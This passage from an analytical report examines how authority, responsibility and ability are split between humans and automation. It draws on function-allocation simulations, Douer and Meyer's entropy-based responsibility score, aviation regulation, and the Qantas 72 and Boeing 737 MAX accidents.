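5. The crews also take management of the vertical path, management of speed and the handling of unusual situations, which gives them all eight.

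Control here means carrying out an instruction, such as entering a speed, and management means working out what the instruction should be.

The researchers combined each of these five divisions of authority with each of the same five divisions of responsibility, which gives 25 allocations. The crews have 0, 3, 4, 5 or 8 blocks, and each larger set includes all the smaller ones. The number of mismatched blocks is therefore the difference between the number the crews carry out and the number they answer for. If the crews carry out three blocks and answer for five, two blocks are mismatched.

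| | Responsibility 1 | Responsibility 2 | Responsibility 3 | Responsibility 4 | Responsibility 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority 1** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| **Authority 2** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Authority 3** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Authority 4** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Authority 5** | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

On the diagonal, whoever does the work is responsible for it. Above the diagonal, the crews are responsible for work the controller does, so they have to monitor the controller. Below it, the controller has to monitor the crews. In the bottom left corner, the crews do everything and the controller is responsible for everything. In the top right corner, the roles are reversed.

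The grid is symmetric about its diagonal, but the people affected differ on each side. Combining authority 2 with responsibility 3 produces one mismatched block, speed control, and so does combining authority 3 with responsibility 2. In the first combination the controller enters the speeds and the crews monitor, and in the second these roles are reversed. A designer needs to know who has to monitor as well as how much monitoring there is.

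This distinction clears up an inconsistency in the paper. Ijtsma and colleagues plot the controller's actions over time for one allocation, which the text identifies as authority 3 with responsibility 2 and the caption as authority 2 with responsibility 3. The text also describes three periods of heavy monitoring by the controller, starting 100, 180 and 480 seconds into the simulation. With authority 2 and responsibility 3, the controller would have nothing to monitor, so the text is probably right.

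### Does responsibility create more work than authority?

Ijtsma and colleagues conclude that the total demand on an agent depends more on how responsibility is allocated than on how authority is allocated. This demand is the number of actions the agent performs plus the number it has to monitor.

The conclusion is surprising, because the assumptions of the study treat the two alike. Each action counts as one unit of work, and so does each act of monitoring. Let P be the number of actions the controller performs, Q the number the controller answers for while somebody else performs them, and m the effort of monitoring an action compared with performing it. The controller's load is then

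P + m × Q

In this study m is 1, so the load is the number of actions that the controller either performs or answers for. The controller performs all eight blocks and answers for none in the top right corner of the grid, and performs none and answers for all eight in the bottom left. The load is the same in both corners, as it is for every other pair of allocations that swap authority and responsibility. The counting rule gives no reason for responsibility to matter more, and neither do Ijtsma and colleagues.

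The more effort monitoring took relative to doing the work, the more responsibility would matter. If checking a speed takes half the effort of setting it, the controller in the bottom left corner has half the load of the one in the top right, and if checking takes twice the effort, that controller has twice the load. The study did not measure m, the effort of monitoring relative to doing the work.

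The assumptions do support a weaker version of the finding, that a controller who remains responsible for all eight blocks has the same load under every allocation of authority. Handing work to the crews only changes the controller's job from acting to monitoring. A designer who looked only at authority would conclude that the controller had less and less to do, and nothing in the last allocation.

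Monitoring also requires information. Bhattacharyya ran the same 25 combinations with and without the priority landing, and recorded each time an agent needed information that another agent had produced. Crews who were responsible for all the work but did none of it needed a lot of this information, because the controller produced everything they had to check. The need for information to do the work, rather than monitor it, was highest when the two sides shared the work roughly equally.

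Bhattacharyya added two runs with a deliberately incoherent allocation, which split closely related actions between air and ground. For example, one agent would work out the distance to the runway and another would use it to start the descent. This greatly increased the information the agents had to exchange. *Computational assessment of different air-ground function allocations* (IJtsma, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) had compared ten allocations and also found that coherence can strongly affect how much information agents need from each other. Two designs with the same number of mismatches can therefore place quite different demands on the people involved.

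### What the counts leave out

The simulated crews and controllers in the Schiphol study are designed to act immediately and never make mistakes, so that any problem that appears must come from the division of work and not from poor training or slow reactions. Ijtsma and colleagues argue that some so-called human factors issues are built into the plan for an operation, and that designers should remove them before paying for the equipment. Bhattacharyya adds that tests with real pilots and controllers usually come too late for major changes.

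The drawback of using perfect agents is that they also monitor perfectly. People are generally poor at watching for rare failures, which is much of why mismatches are dangerous. The simulation can show that a controller would have to monitor something 200 times in a quarter of an hour, but not whether the controller would notice the one time something was wrong.

The monitoring actions are also placeholders, which take up a place in the schedule but don't represent looking at a display, understanding it or deciding to intervene. Bhattacharyya later distinguished basic monitoring, in which the responsible agent checks one sign that an action has worked, from complete monitoring, which uses all the information that the action itself used. For example, a controller could glance at an aircraft's speed or recalculate what the speed should be. These are lower and upper limits on the work a real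 controller would do.

All mismatches count equally, although some may be there for a good reason. Bhattacharyya points out that designers may deliberately make one agent responsible for another's work so that the work is checked. Removing that mismatch would lower the count but could make the operation less safe. The count also does not show whether a crew has five minutes or five seconds to correct a mistake. It depends on how the modeller divides up the work, so splitting "control waypoints" into two functions would add a mismatch without changing anything in the cockpit.

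The case study's most serious omission is ability. Bhattacharyya defines capability separately from authority and responsibility, but every simulated agent performs every action equally well, so the case study cannot show when an allocation gives an agent more than it can handle.

An allocation with a zero in the grid may therefore still break the consistency rule. With authority 5 and responsibility 5, the crews do everything and are responsible for everything, including working out the landing order when one aircraft needs priority. The simulation does not test whether a crew busy with its own descent could work out that order.

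The evidence for the measures is limited as well. Johnson calls them validated because they detected problems that earlier research had described, such as automation that replaces manual work with monitoring. The researchers had designed the measures around those problems, so this shows that the measures work as intended, but not that a cockpit with three mismatches leads to more errors than a cockpit with one. Testing that would require comparing the counts with the performance of real crews.

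### Starting from responsibility

The Schiphol grid tests allocations that somebody has already thought of. Bhattacharyya also developed a method to search for new ones. The method treats responsibility as fixed, as a designer usually must when the law has already assigned it, and looks for the best allocation of authority.

The method represents the work as a network. Each action is a point, weighted by how often agents perform it. A line joins two actions when one uses information that the other produces, and its weight is the number of times this happens. A single simulator run supplies these numbers. An optimisation program then divides the network into a group of actions for the crews and a group for the controller. Whenever a division creates a mismatch, the method adds a monitoring action to the network, along with the information that action needs.

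The best division depends on the goal. One of Bhattacharyya's goals was to minimize the information passed between air and ground, which might suit operations where hacking is a concern. The other was to maximize it, so that more than one agent knows about each action and can step in. Combining these two goals with five allocations of responsibility and six conditions on workload gives 60 problems to solve.

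One of the conditions limits the total amount of monitoring assigned to the controller. This partly accounts for ability, since a person can only watch so much. But an allocation could meet the limit and still require the controller to monitor something they have no means of judging.

### Recording permission separately

In Work Models that Compute, an agent either executes an action or does not, so there is no place to record that a pilot may cancel what the autopilot is doing. Task models can record this. They are diagrams that break a person's goal into smaller and smaller tasks and show their order.

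Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019), in *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions*, extended a task-modelling notation called HAMSTERS to show function allocation, authority and responsibility separately. Authority here means permission, including permission to start a task or make a decision. They recommend listing an activity's expected outcomes so that, if something goes wrong, investigators can compare them with what happened and trace the difference to the user or the system.

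To show why the separation matters, they applied it to a well-known ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. On their reading, a person can gain authority as the level of automation rises. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and has all the authority. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, which gives the person a small amount of authority, the right to ask. A designer who chooses a level therefore still has to decide who may do what.

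At level 6, the computer announces what it is going to do, and the person has a limited time to veto it. Bouzekri and colleagues assign responsibility to the person if there is a veto and to the computer, meaning the people behind it, if there is not. Users can therefore avoid all responsibility by doing nothing, which gives them a strong reason not to veto. Woods had described much the same pressure on the users of expert systems. The arrangement also does not account for whether the time allowed is long enough to judge the computer's plan.

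Their reading of a Level 2 car shows how much the count depends on who is entered as responsible. They make the driver responsible for everything except steering and speed while the system is on. The car controls both, so neither function has a mismatch. NHTSA's public guide calls the same driver "fully responsible", which would produce two mismatches. The notation would show exactly where the two accounts differ, but the designer still has to decide which one to enter.

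The notation describes a pilot's or driver's position more fully than the simulator does. It can show that a driver is not steering, may take over at any time and is responsible for the result. The simulator would record the first and last of these, but not the driver's authority to take over. Neither can show whether the driver would notice in time that they needed to take over. Bouzekri and colleagues illustrate their notation with the Game of 15, a simple number game. A cockpit would be a much harder test, because the pilot's ability to step in changes from minute to minute.

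## How much of an outcome does the operator really determine?

Counting mismatched functions relies on who carries out each function, which can be misleading. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on carries out the function, although the light in effect determines the decision. Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a score for how much such a person contributes to the result in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They call this contribution causal responsibility and contrast it with role responsibility, the duties that come with a job.

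### Measuring the operator's share

The score is based on entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible results, where p is the probability of each result. For the 90% coin, this gives 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47.

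Douer and Meyer compare the entropy of the outcome before and after learning everything the automation sensed, concluded and recommended:

score = entropy left in the outcome once the automation's variables are known ÷ total entropy of the outcome

In the model, only the human can cause the uncertainty that remains once the automation's variables are known. The operator's score is 0 if those variables fully determine the outcome and 1 if they don't help predict it.

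Suppose an alarm is on half the time, and an operator does what it indicates 90% of the time, whether it is on or off. The operator then acts on half of all occasions, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows what the alarm indicated can predict the operator's action correctly 90% of the time, which reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits. The score is therefore 0.47. If the operator follows the alarm 99% of the time, the score falls to 0.08.

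The first operator goes against the alarm in one case out of ten but scores nearly a half because those cases are hard to predict, so the score is not a percentage of decisions.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to an imagined weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not, with an operator who decides whether to attack. They assumed that the operator knows how accurate the machine is and makes the best possible use of its advice. The score then depends mainly on the sensitivity of the operator and the machine, which is how well each can tell targets from other objects. Once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the score drops below 20%. If the two are equally sensitive, the score is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine's advice adds little to what the operator sees.

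A rational operator also relies less on a good machine if its designers' priorities differed from the operator's. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the score was under 10% when both used similar evidence thresholds for calling something a target. It rose to 40–50% when their thresholds differed more than tenfold.

The score was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or only had the chance to stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a "human in the loop" does not ensure that the human has much influence. But their model ignores time, and an operator with two seconds to stop an attack is in a different position from one whose approval the machine must wait for.

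### The job description and the score

In a cheese factory in Israel, a control-room operator watches over 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator trusts the signal and presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated what the operator should do.

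About 99.975% of the alerts are correct. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was full about 90% of the time. Even when the operator thinks the tank still has milk, the alert has only about a 0.2% chance of being false. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and an unnecessary trip up the ladder to check costs 750 in lost production. At these costs, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a false alert is above roughly 13%. So the best policy is always to obey the alert, which makes the operator's score 0.

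The factory nevertheless makes the operator responsible for choosing the correct response to alerts. The operator therefore has full responsibility but makes no contribution of their own. The score reveals this problem, but the count of mismatched functions would be zero because the same person presses the button and is responsible for it.

This alone does not break the consistency rule, because the operator has the authority to check the tank and the physical ability to climb the ladder. The score comes closer to measuring control. Flemisch and colleagues wanted responsibility to follow control, but they had no procedure for measuring control.

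Douer and colleagues also described three incidents to five people at the factory and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss. In one, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five rated the operator's responsibility low, while the shift supervisor, finance chief, quality manager and production worker rated it high. In another, the operator delayed production by 15 minutes to check the tank and found that the alert was correct. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay. Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal, and five people are too few to show how common such judgements are.

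The managers had a better argument in the first incident than you would expect from the score of 0. The shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. The supervisor said the operator could have called to ask. The calculation covers the average alert and allows only two responses, flushing the tank or climbing up to check it. A phone call would have taken little effort and provided much stronger evidence than the operator's own memory.

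### What people did in the laboratory

The cheese-factory calculation shows what an ideal operator would do. To find out what people actually do, Douer and Meyer (2019) ran two experiments with students at Tel Aviv University, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. The students acted as quality inspectors. They saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide whether it was an intact item or a defective one. Defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed a classification system's verdict. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

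The first experiment had 60 participants. For half of them, the intact and defective items overlapped so much that even an ideal inspector working alone would be right only about 69% of the time. For the other half, the figure was about 87%. Everyone worked with two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%, for 100 trials each. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for practice. The second experiment had 30 participants, all with the harder task. Their two systems were equally good at telling intact items from defective ones, but one was so cautious that it flagged 65% of the intact items as defective.

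Afterwards the participants rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares these ratings with the score of an ideal inspector and the average score calculated from what participants did.

| Participants' task | System | Ideal score | Measured score | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Harder | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
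| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Harder (second experiment) | More accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Harder (second experiment) | Over-cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the ideal and measured scores had a correlation of 0.98, and Douer and Meyer conclude that the model predicts behaviour well. But a correlation only shows that the two scores rise together. A straight line fitted to the six pairs gives a measured score of about 37% when the ideal score is zero, and rises by about 0.6 points for each point of ideal score. People therefore kept a substantial share of the decision even when they should have given up nearly all of it.

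The largest gap, 34 points, appeared when people with the harder task had the more accurate system. They performed worse than the system would have alone, which Douer and Meyer attribute to overconfidence. The same gap reappeared in the second experiment, and the participants' extra influence in these conditions made the results worse.

Participants judged their own contribution fairly well, and their ratings rose and fell with the measured scores. But the ratings depended more on how good participants thought the system was than on what they had contributed. An operator who overestimates a machine may therefore underestimate their own part in the outcome.

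One further question measured how people judged another person's responsibility, by asking whether a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". The answers followed the same pattern as the self-ratings, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged others much as they judged themselves. The evidence for this is weak. The question about others concerned responsibility, while the questions about oneself concerned reliance and contribution. Douer and Meyer also rescaled the averages before comparing them, which can show that two sets of ratings move together but can hide a difference in their overall level. The factory study cites the laboratory work as finding that people assign more responsibility to others, but the laboratory paper reports no such difference.

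### Where the score misleads

Suppose the alarm is on half the time and is wrong in one case out of ten, whether on or off. The table shows how five imaginary operators would score.

| Operator | Score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the alarm | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides it only when it is wrong | 0.47 | 100% |
| Overrides it at random in a tenth of cases | 0.47 | 82% |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
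| Always does the opposite | 0 | 10% |

The second and third operators have the same score, although one corrects every error and the other mostly adds new ones. The formula counts any unpredictability as a human contribution. The last operator reverses every decision and scores 0, because the outcome is perfectly predictable from what the alarm indicated.

Douer and Meyer's ideal score partly avoids this problem because it assumes a rational operator, who would never toss a coin. Their measured score does not make that assumption, so it makes sense only next to the ideal score and a record of how often the operator was right, as in the experiments, where a measured score of 46% against an ideal of 12% indicated harmful interference.

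The score can also understate an operator's influence. Suppose an inspector never looks at the alarm, and the two are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree in about 90% of cases because both are usually right. If the alarm is on half the time, the inspector scores about 0.45 despite having made every decision alone.

*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) suggests a remedy by defining causal entropy, the uncertainty left in an outcome after someone sets a variable rather than observing it. Switching the alarm on or off by hand would not affect this inspector's decisions, so all the uncertainty about them would remain. Using causal entropy as the numerator of Douer and Meyer's fraction would correctly give the inspector a score of 1.

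An operator who rightly agrees with a good machine scores low too. Douer and Meyer accept this because the outcome would have been the same without the operator. They warn that such people may be blamed for results they hardly influenced, and suggest giving them duties where they can contribute more. However, the score weights decisions by how often they occur, not by their consequences. An operator who overrides the alarm once in a thousand cases scores about 0.01, even if that one override prevents an explosion.

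The calculation also assumes that the operator's behaviour is stable. The motorway driver's attention may fade over forty minutes, so a single score for the whole trip would mix periods of alertness and drowsiness. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the score separately for different periods.

### Judging a single event

An average over many decisions cannot show how much an operator contributed to one accident, as Douer and Meyer acknowledged in 2019. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), they therefore added two measures for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares the best estimate from all the information with the estimates from the machine's information alone and from the person's alone. The second, reasonableness, compares the expected value of the person's choice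 with that of the best choice available at the time.

In their worked example, 20% of items have a fault. The machine reports a fault, which alone would raise the probability of a fault to 72%. The operator's own observation alone would lower it to 1%. Together they give 8%, so the operator rejects the warning, but the item turns out to be faulty. The operator contributed 79% of the information, yet the choice was fully reasonable. An operator can therefore contribute heavily to a bad outcome without doing anything wrong.

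Douer and Meyer present the 79% as a benchmark. It describes an ideal operator who combined the evidence correctly, not what the actual person was thinking. The reasonableness measure has a different problem. It depends on the size of the numbers used for gains and losses. In one of their examples, the slightly worse of two options is 78% reasonable. If every gain and loss were ten times larger, for instance because the amounts were stated in a smaller currency unit, the same option would be less than 10% reasonable.

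Other researchers start from what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) divides blame between human and AI according to what each knew and the expected consequences of alternative decisions. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) measures an agent's degree of responsibility by comparing its action with the one that would have made the outcome least likely. This comes closer to the factory managers' question, since it could count the phone call the operator did not make.

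It also suits the motorway crash better. In the last second, the driver can do little to make the crash less likely, so the driver's degree of responsibility for braking late is close to zero. But if the driver was looking at a phone half a minute earlier, watching the road instead might have prevented the crash. An investigator therefore has to decide which of the driver's acts to judge before calculating any of these measures.

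## Do pilots have the authority and ability that their responsibility assumes?

Under section 91.3 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain this in writing if the regulator asks.

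The rule does not mention ability or automation. Billings took the pilot's responsibility as given and worked out what a pilot would need to bear it. Whether pilots have those things depends on how the aircraft works, what its maker has told them and how much time they have.

### What regulators expect a captain to know

US agencies do not hold a captain responsible for every mistake on board, as a literal reading of the rule would require. *The Pilot in Command and the FARS* (Speciale and Venhuizen, 2007) shows this by reviewing cases in which pilots appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) against penalties from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Board may excuse a captain who faced a real emergency, was misled by an air traffic controller, or reasonably relied on a colleague. Since 1992 it has accepted reliance on a colleague only if the task was the colleague's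 job, the captain had no separate duty or ability to check it, and the captain had no reason for doubt.

When an aircraft has defects, the Board asks whether the captain knew or should have known about them. In a 1984 case, an FAA inspector found faults in an old cargo aircraft, and the pilot's employer later told him that a repair station had fixed them. After the pilot's next trip, the inspector found that some faults remained. The Board agreed that the pilot had reasonably relied on his employer, but it kept the violation on his record and only reduced his suspension from sixty days to ten.

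These tests take some account of ability, because they ask what the captain could have found out. A captain misled by a flight computer would probably have to rely on the test for defects, since the excuse about colleagues covers only crew members the regulations require. The cases concern pilots' licences and do not settle who caused a crash or who should pay for it.

### Limits that stop the pilot and limits that push back

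The regulation gives the pilot legal permission, but the aircraft's software may allow less. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Engineers can program these computers with limits, called flight-envelope protection, that keep the aircraft from stalling, banking too steeply or manoeuvring hard enough to damage itself.

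The limits can be hard or soft, as with the lane-change protection that Inagaki and Sheridan described for cars. Airbus chose hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the system is working normally, however far they move the stick. Boeing chose soft limits for its 777 and 787.

The case for hard limits is clearest when an aircraft is about to hit a mountain. The pilot needs the steepest climb the aircraft can manage, and can get it by pulling the stick all the way back while the computers prevent a stall. Without the limits, a frightened pilot has a few seconds to judge how hard to pull to clear the mountain without stalling.

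The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot might reasonably choose to damage the aircraft to avoid a collision. The limits also depend on sensors, and a pilot may be able to recognize a sensor error that the computer cannot detect.

Under the consistency rule, a hard limit lowers the pilot's authority because the designers doubt the pilot's ability near the edge of the flight envelope. The manufacturer should then be responsible for what happens when the limit wrongly stops the pilot. A soft limit leaves authority and responsibility with the pilot, which is fair only if the pilot can tell within seconds whether the computer is right. Section 91.3 does not distinguish between aircraft with hard limits and aircraft with soft limits.

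### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when its flight control computers suddenly pitched the nose down. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigators, the ATSB, traced this to false data about the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that angle is too large, the aircraft stalls, and lowering the nose is the right response.

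Three units on the aircraft supplied this measurement. Normally the computers averaged the first two readings and used the third as a check. If either of the first two jumped away from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. One unit began sending brief false spikes, and the method could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The faulty unit labelled its air data as valid, so the crew saw no message identifying the fault, although they received many other warnings, most of them spurious.

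The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The autopilot had disconnected before the first pitch-down, but the flight control computers keep working when a pilot flies by hand, so switching off the autopilot could not have prevented either one.

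For those two seconds, the captain's final authority had little practical effect. The crew regained the altitude, worked through the failure messages, concluded that the aircraft might pitch down again, and landed at the nearest suitable airport fifty minutes after the first upset. The investigators judged the crew's actions timely and appropriate. They addressed their lessons to the makers of complex systems, and Airbus redesigned the calculation.

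This event is also weaker evidence against hard limits than it may appear. It was the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and the investigators thought the flaw was very unlikely to cause a worse outcome. Comparing the two kinds of limit would also require knowing how many stalls the protections had prevented, which the accident record does not show.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

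The 737 MAX breached every part of the consistency rule. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high, as AirlineRatings explains. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Each command could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could act again a few seconds after the pilot had corrected it.

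The Qantas computers compared three angle-of-attack readings and still acted on false data. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so it lacked the ability to tell a steep climb from a broken sensor, yet it had the authority to make large changes to the aircraft's pitch.

Pilots had the authority to override MCAS, because they could switch off the electric motors that move the tail. But their manuals did not describe MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped any automatic tail movement that pushed the nose down. Boeing removed that effect for MCAS, so pulling back, the most natural reaction to a falling nose, no longer stopped the automatic movement.

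Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false MCAS activation immediately and correct it without exceptional skill or strength. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a badly calibrated sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it many times with the trim switches on his control wheel, then handed over to the first officer, who corrected less each time. Near the end, the first officer was pulling the column with 103 pounds of force. The aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

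Before publishing KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's investigators gave the victims' families a presentation, which The Jakarta Post (2019) obtained. It listed design errors, approval based on incorrect assumptions and a lack of information for pilots about handling failures. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the final report and describes Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that also required the other factors. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, those other factors included weaknesses in the crew's training and teamwork, the difficulty of handling several alerts at once, and a maintenance failure that left the sensor's bad calibration undetected.

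The findings about the crew do not justify Boeing's assumption, because a design that relies on pilots as a safeguard has to work with the pilots airlines actually employ, even on a bad day with several alarms sounding. The investigators reached a similar conclusion. They recommended better cockpit alerts and allowing for a more diverse population of pilots, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*.

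Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, MCAS acted on a false sensor reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. By then Boeing had sent airlines a notice explaining what to do. The crew did switch off the electric motors, but the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still near take-off power, and the force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. When they restored power to the motors, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

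Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause, citing "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" (quoted in AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The NTSB agreed that these inputs were a cause, but said that the crew's poor management of the flight and the airline's insufficient preparation also contributed (AVweb, *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*). According to THISDAY (2022), the NTSB concluded that a crew following Boeing's procedure could have flown through the emergency.

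The US and Ethiopian investigators each had a possible reason for bias, since Boeing is American and the airline is Ethiopian. But according to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*, France's investigators, who had analysed the flight recorders, agreed with the NTSB that the Ethiopian report left out human factors. Their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the US criticism as a defence of Boeing.

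Even if the criticism is right, it doesn't show that the crew had enough ability. Unlike the Lion Air pilots, the Ethiopian pilots had the information, and better preparation might have helped them use it. But reading a notice is different from following it at low altitude with alarms sounding, when every failure to control speed makes the remedy harder to apply. The airline and Boeing are both responsible, the airline for preparing its pilots and Boeing for a design that demanded so much of them.

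### Finding conflicts before the aircraft flies

Designers can look for some of these conflicts in advance. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, define authority over a resource, such as the control of a vehicle's path. An agent with access may use the resource when it is free. An agent with pre-emptability may take it from another agent. An agent with a control guarantee may keep the resource without the other agent taking it back. A hard envelope limit gives the flight computers something close to a control guarantee. If two agents both have pre-emptability, they can keep taking control from each other, much as the Lion Air captain and MCAS did with the tail.

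*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) presents a method that uses Petri nets to detect conflicts between a pilot and an autopilot. A Petri net is a diagram of states and the changes between them. Tokens mark the current states, and a change can happen only if every state it starts from has a token.

The model uses one token for what the autopilot is doing and another for what the pilot has reason to believe it is doing. When the pilot presses a button, both tokens move. If the autopilot changes mode and the pilot misses it, only the autopilot's token moves, and any later change that needs both tokens in the old state is blocked. Analysts can therefore search for blocked changes instead of listing every false belief a pilot could hold.

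They applied the method to an autopilot they had designed from real examples and found three such conflicts. They then put ten light-aircraft pilots in a simulator to see whether the conflicts caused problems.

| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met the conflict | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed to lose speed after the pilot told it to level off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, with its own alarm silenced by the speed alarm | 10 | 10 | 7 |
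| Levelled off near maximum speed instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The unwanted climb was the most dangerous, because a controller had asked the pilots to level off to avoid another aircraft 600 feet above. Seven pilots missed it according to the individual results, or eight according to the paper's summary. The pilots had been busy programming instructions into the autopilot. When the autopilot levelled off instead of descending, most noticed something odd, but only one said he had understood what it was doing.

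All ten pilots had the authority to switch the autopilot off at any time. They had also studied these behaviours and practised recovering from them shortly before the test, so ignorance cannot explain the results, although it partly explains the Lion Air accident. After the disconnection they only had to press one button, yet half of them took 18 seconds or longer to make a useful response. That is a long time compared with the immediate recognition that Boeing assumed, but these pilots had much less experience of automation than airline crews.

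The test was small. All the pilots encountered the conflicts in the same order, so the differences between conflicts may partly reflect how busy the pilots were at the time. The method treated all three conflicts alike and may miss others. Designers can use it to decide where to test, but they still need to test with pilots to find out how serious a conflict is.

Pizziol and colleagues suggest changing the autopilot's logic, explaining its behaviour on the display or training pilots regularly. But a warning only helps if the pilot notices it. In an experiment that Tessier and Dehais describe, 13 people remotely steered a ground robot to identify a target. Partway through, the experimenters simulated a battery failure, and the robot began trying to return to base. Nine people missed all three signs of this on the screen and went on steering against the robot. Eye tracking showed that they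 had kept looking at the video.

In a second experiment with 11 people, the screen replaced the video for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning. Nine gave control back immediately. The other two understood the problem but thought they had time to finish. The message gave operators the information they had been missing and left the decision to them. Taking a display away from a pilot would be riskier, particularly if the system had misjudged where the pilot was looking.

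Tessier and Dehais also propose giving authority to whichever agent is more capable at the time. The system would then have to estimate the human's state from signs such as gaze and heart rate, and at that point the researchers had only early results.

### Delegating authority but not responsibility

In the 2026 talk that Aerospace America reported, Pritchett said that, legally, a human can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. The pilot must then wait for a rare problem, spot it and take over fast enough, often with incomplete information and fading flying skills. She argued that most automation makes this harder because it cannot detect its own limits and signal that it needs help.

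Her description fits an autopilot that the crew has switched on. It fits MCAS less well, because Boeing, not the pilots, had delegated authority to it, and the Lion Air crew could hardly take back authority they did not know it had. The Qantas pilots had not delegated authority to their computers either, because the protections were active whether or not the crew wanted them.

A broader criticism from business ethics is that pilots have lost the decision-making power that their responsibility assumes. On this view, automation has taken over real control of the aircraft, while the law still treats the captain as the final authority. When something unexpected happens, the pilot can no longer act adequately but still gets the blame. Automation also presents the situation in categories that its designers chose, which can interfere with the feel for an aircraft that pilots develop by handling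 it.

Giving some of the responsibility to the technology is one possible answer, but defenders of this criticism warn that it could weaken pilots' skills further and leave more to machines that cope badly with surprises. They would rather redesign the cockpit, the work and the training so that pilots regain enough control to justify their responsibility.

This remedy would raise ability and authority without lowering responsibility, so it would satisfy the consistency rule if it worked. But pilots get little practice. They fly by hand for only two to seven minutes of an average flight, Pritchett said in Volpe's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017). More manual flying would help them keep their handling skills, but it would not teach them what a hidden function does. For example, it would not have shown the Qantas crew that a data unit was mislabelling its readings.

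The claim that pilots have lost their decision power is also too strong as a general description. They do lose it in some situations, but they can regain it. On Qantas 72, the crew lost control for a couple of seconds and then made every important decision for the rest of the flight.

### Rescued flights and smaller crews

Accident reports understate what pilots can do because they include only the flights that pilots failed to save. Pritchett said that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that crews usually handle them routinely. In just over half of accidents, the pilots cannot resolve a technical malfunction. Counting those accidents as evidence that automation should replace pilots ignores the much larger number of malfunctions that did not lead to accidents.

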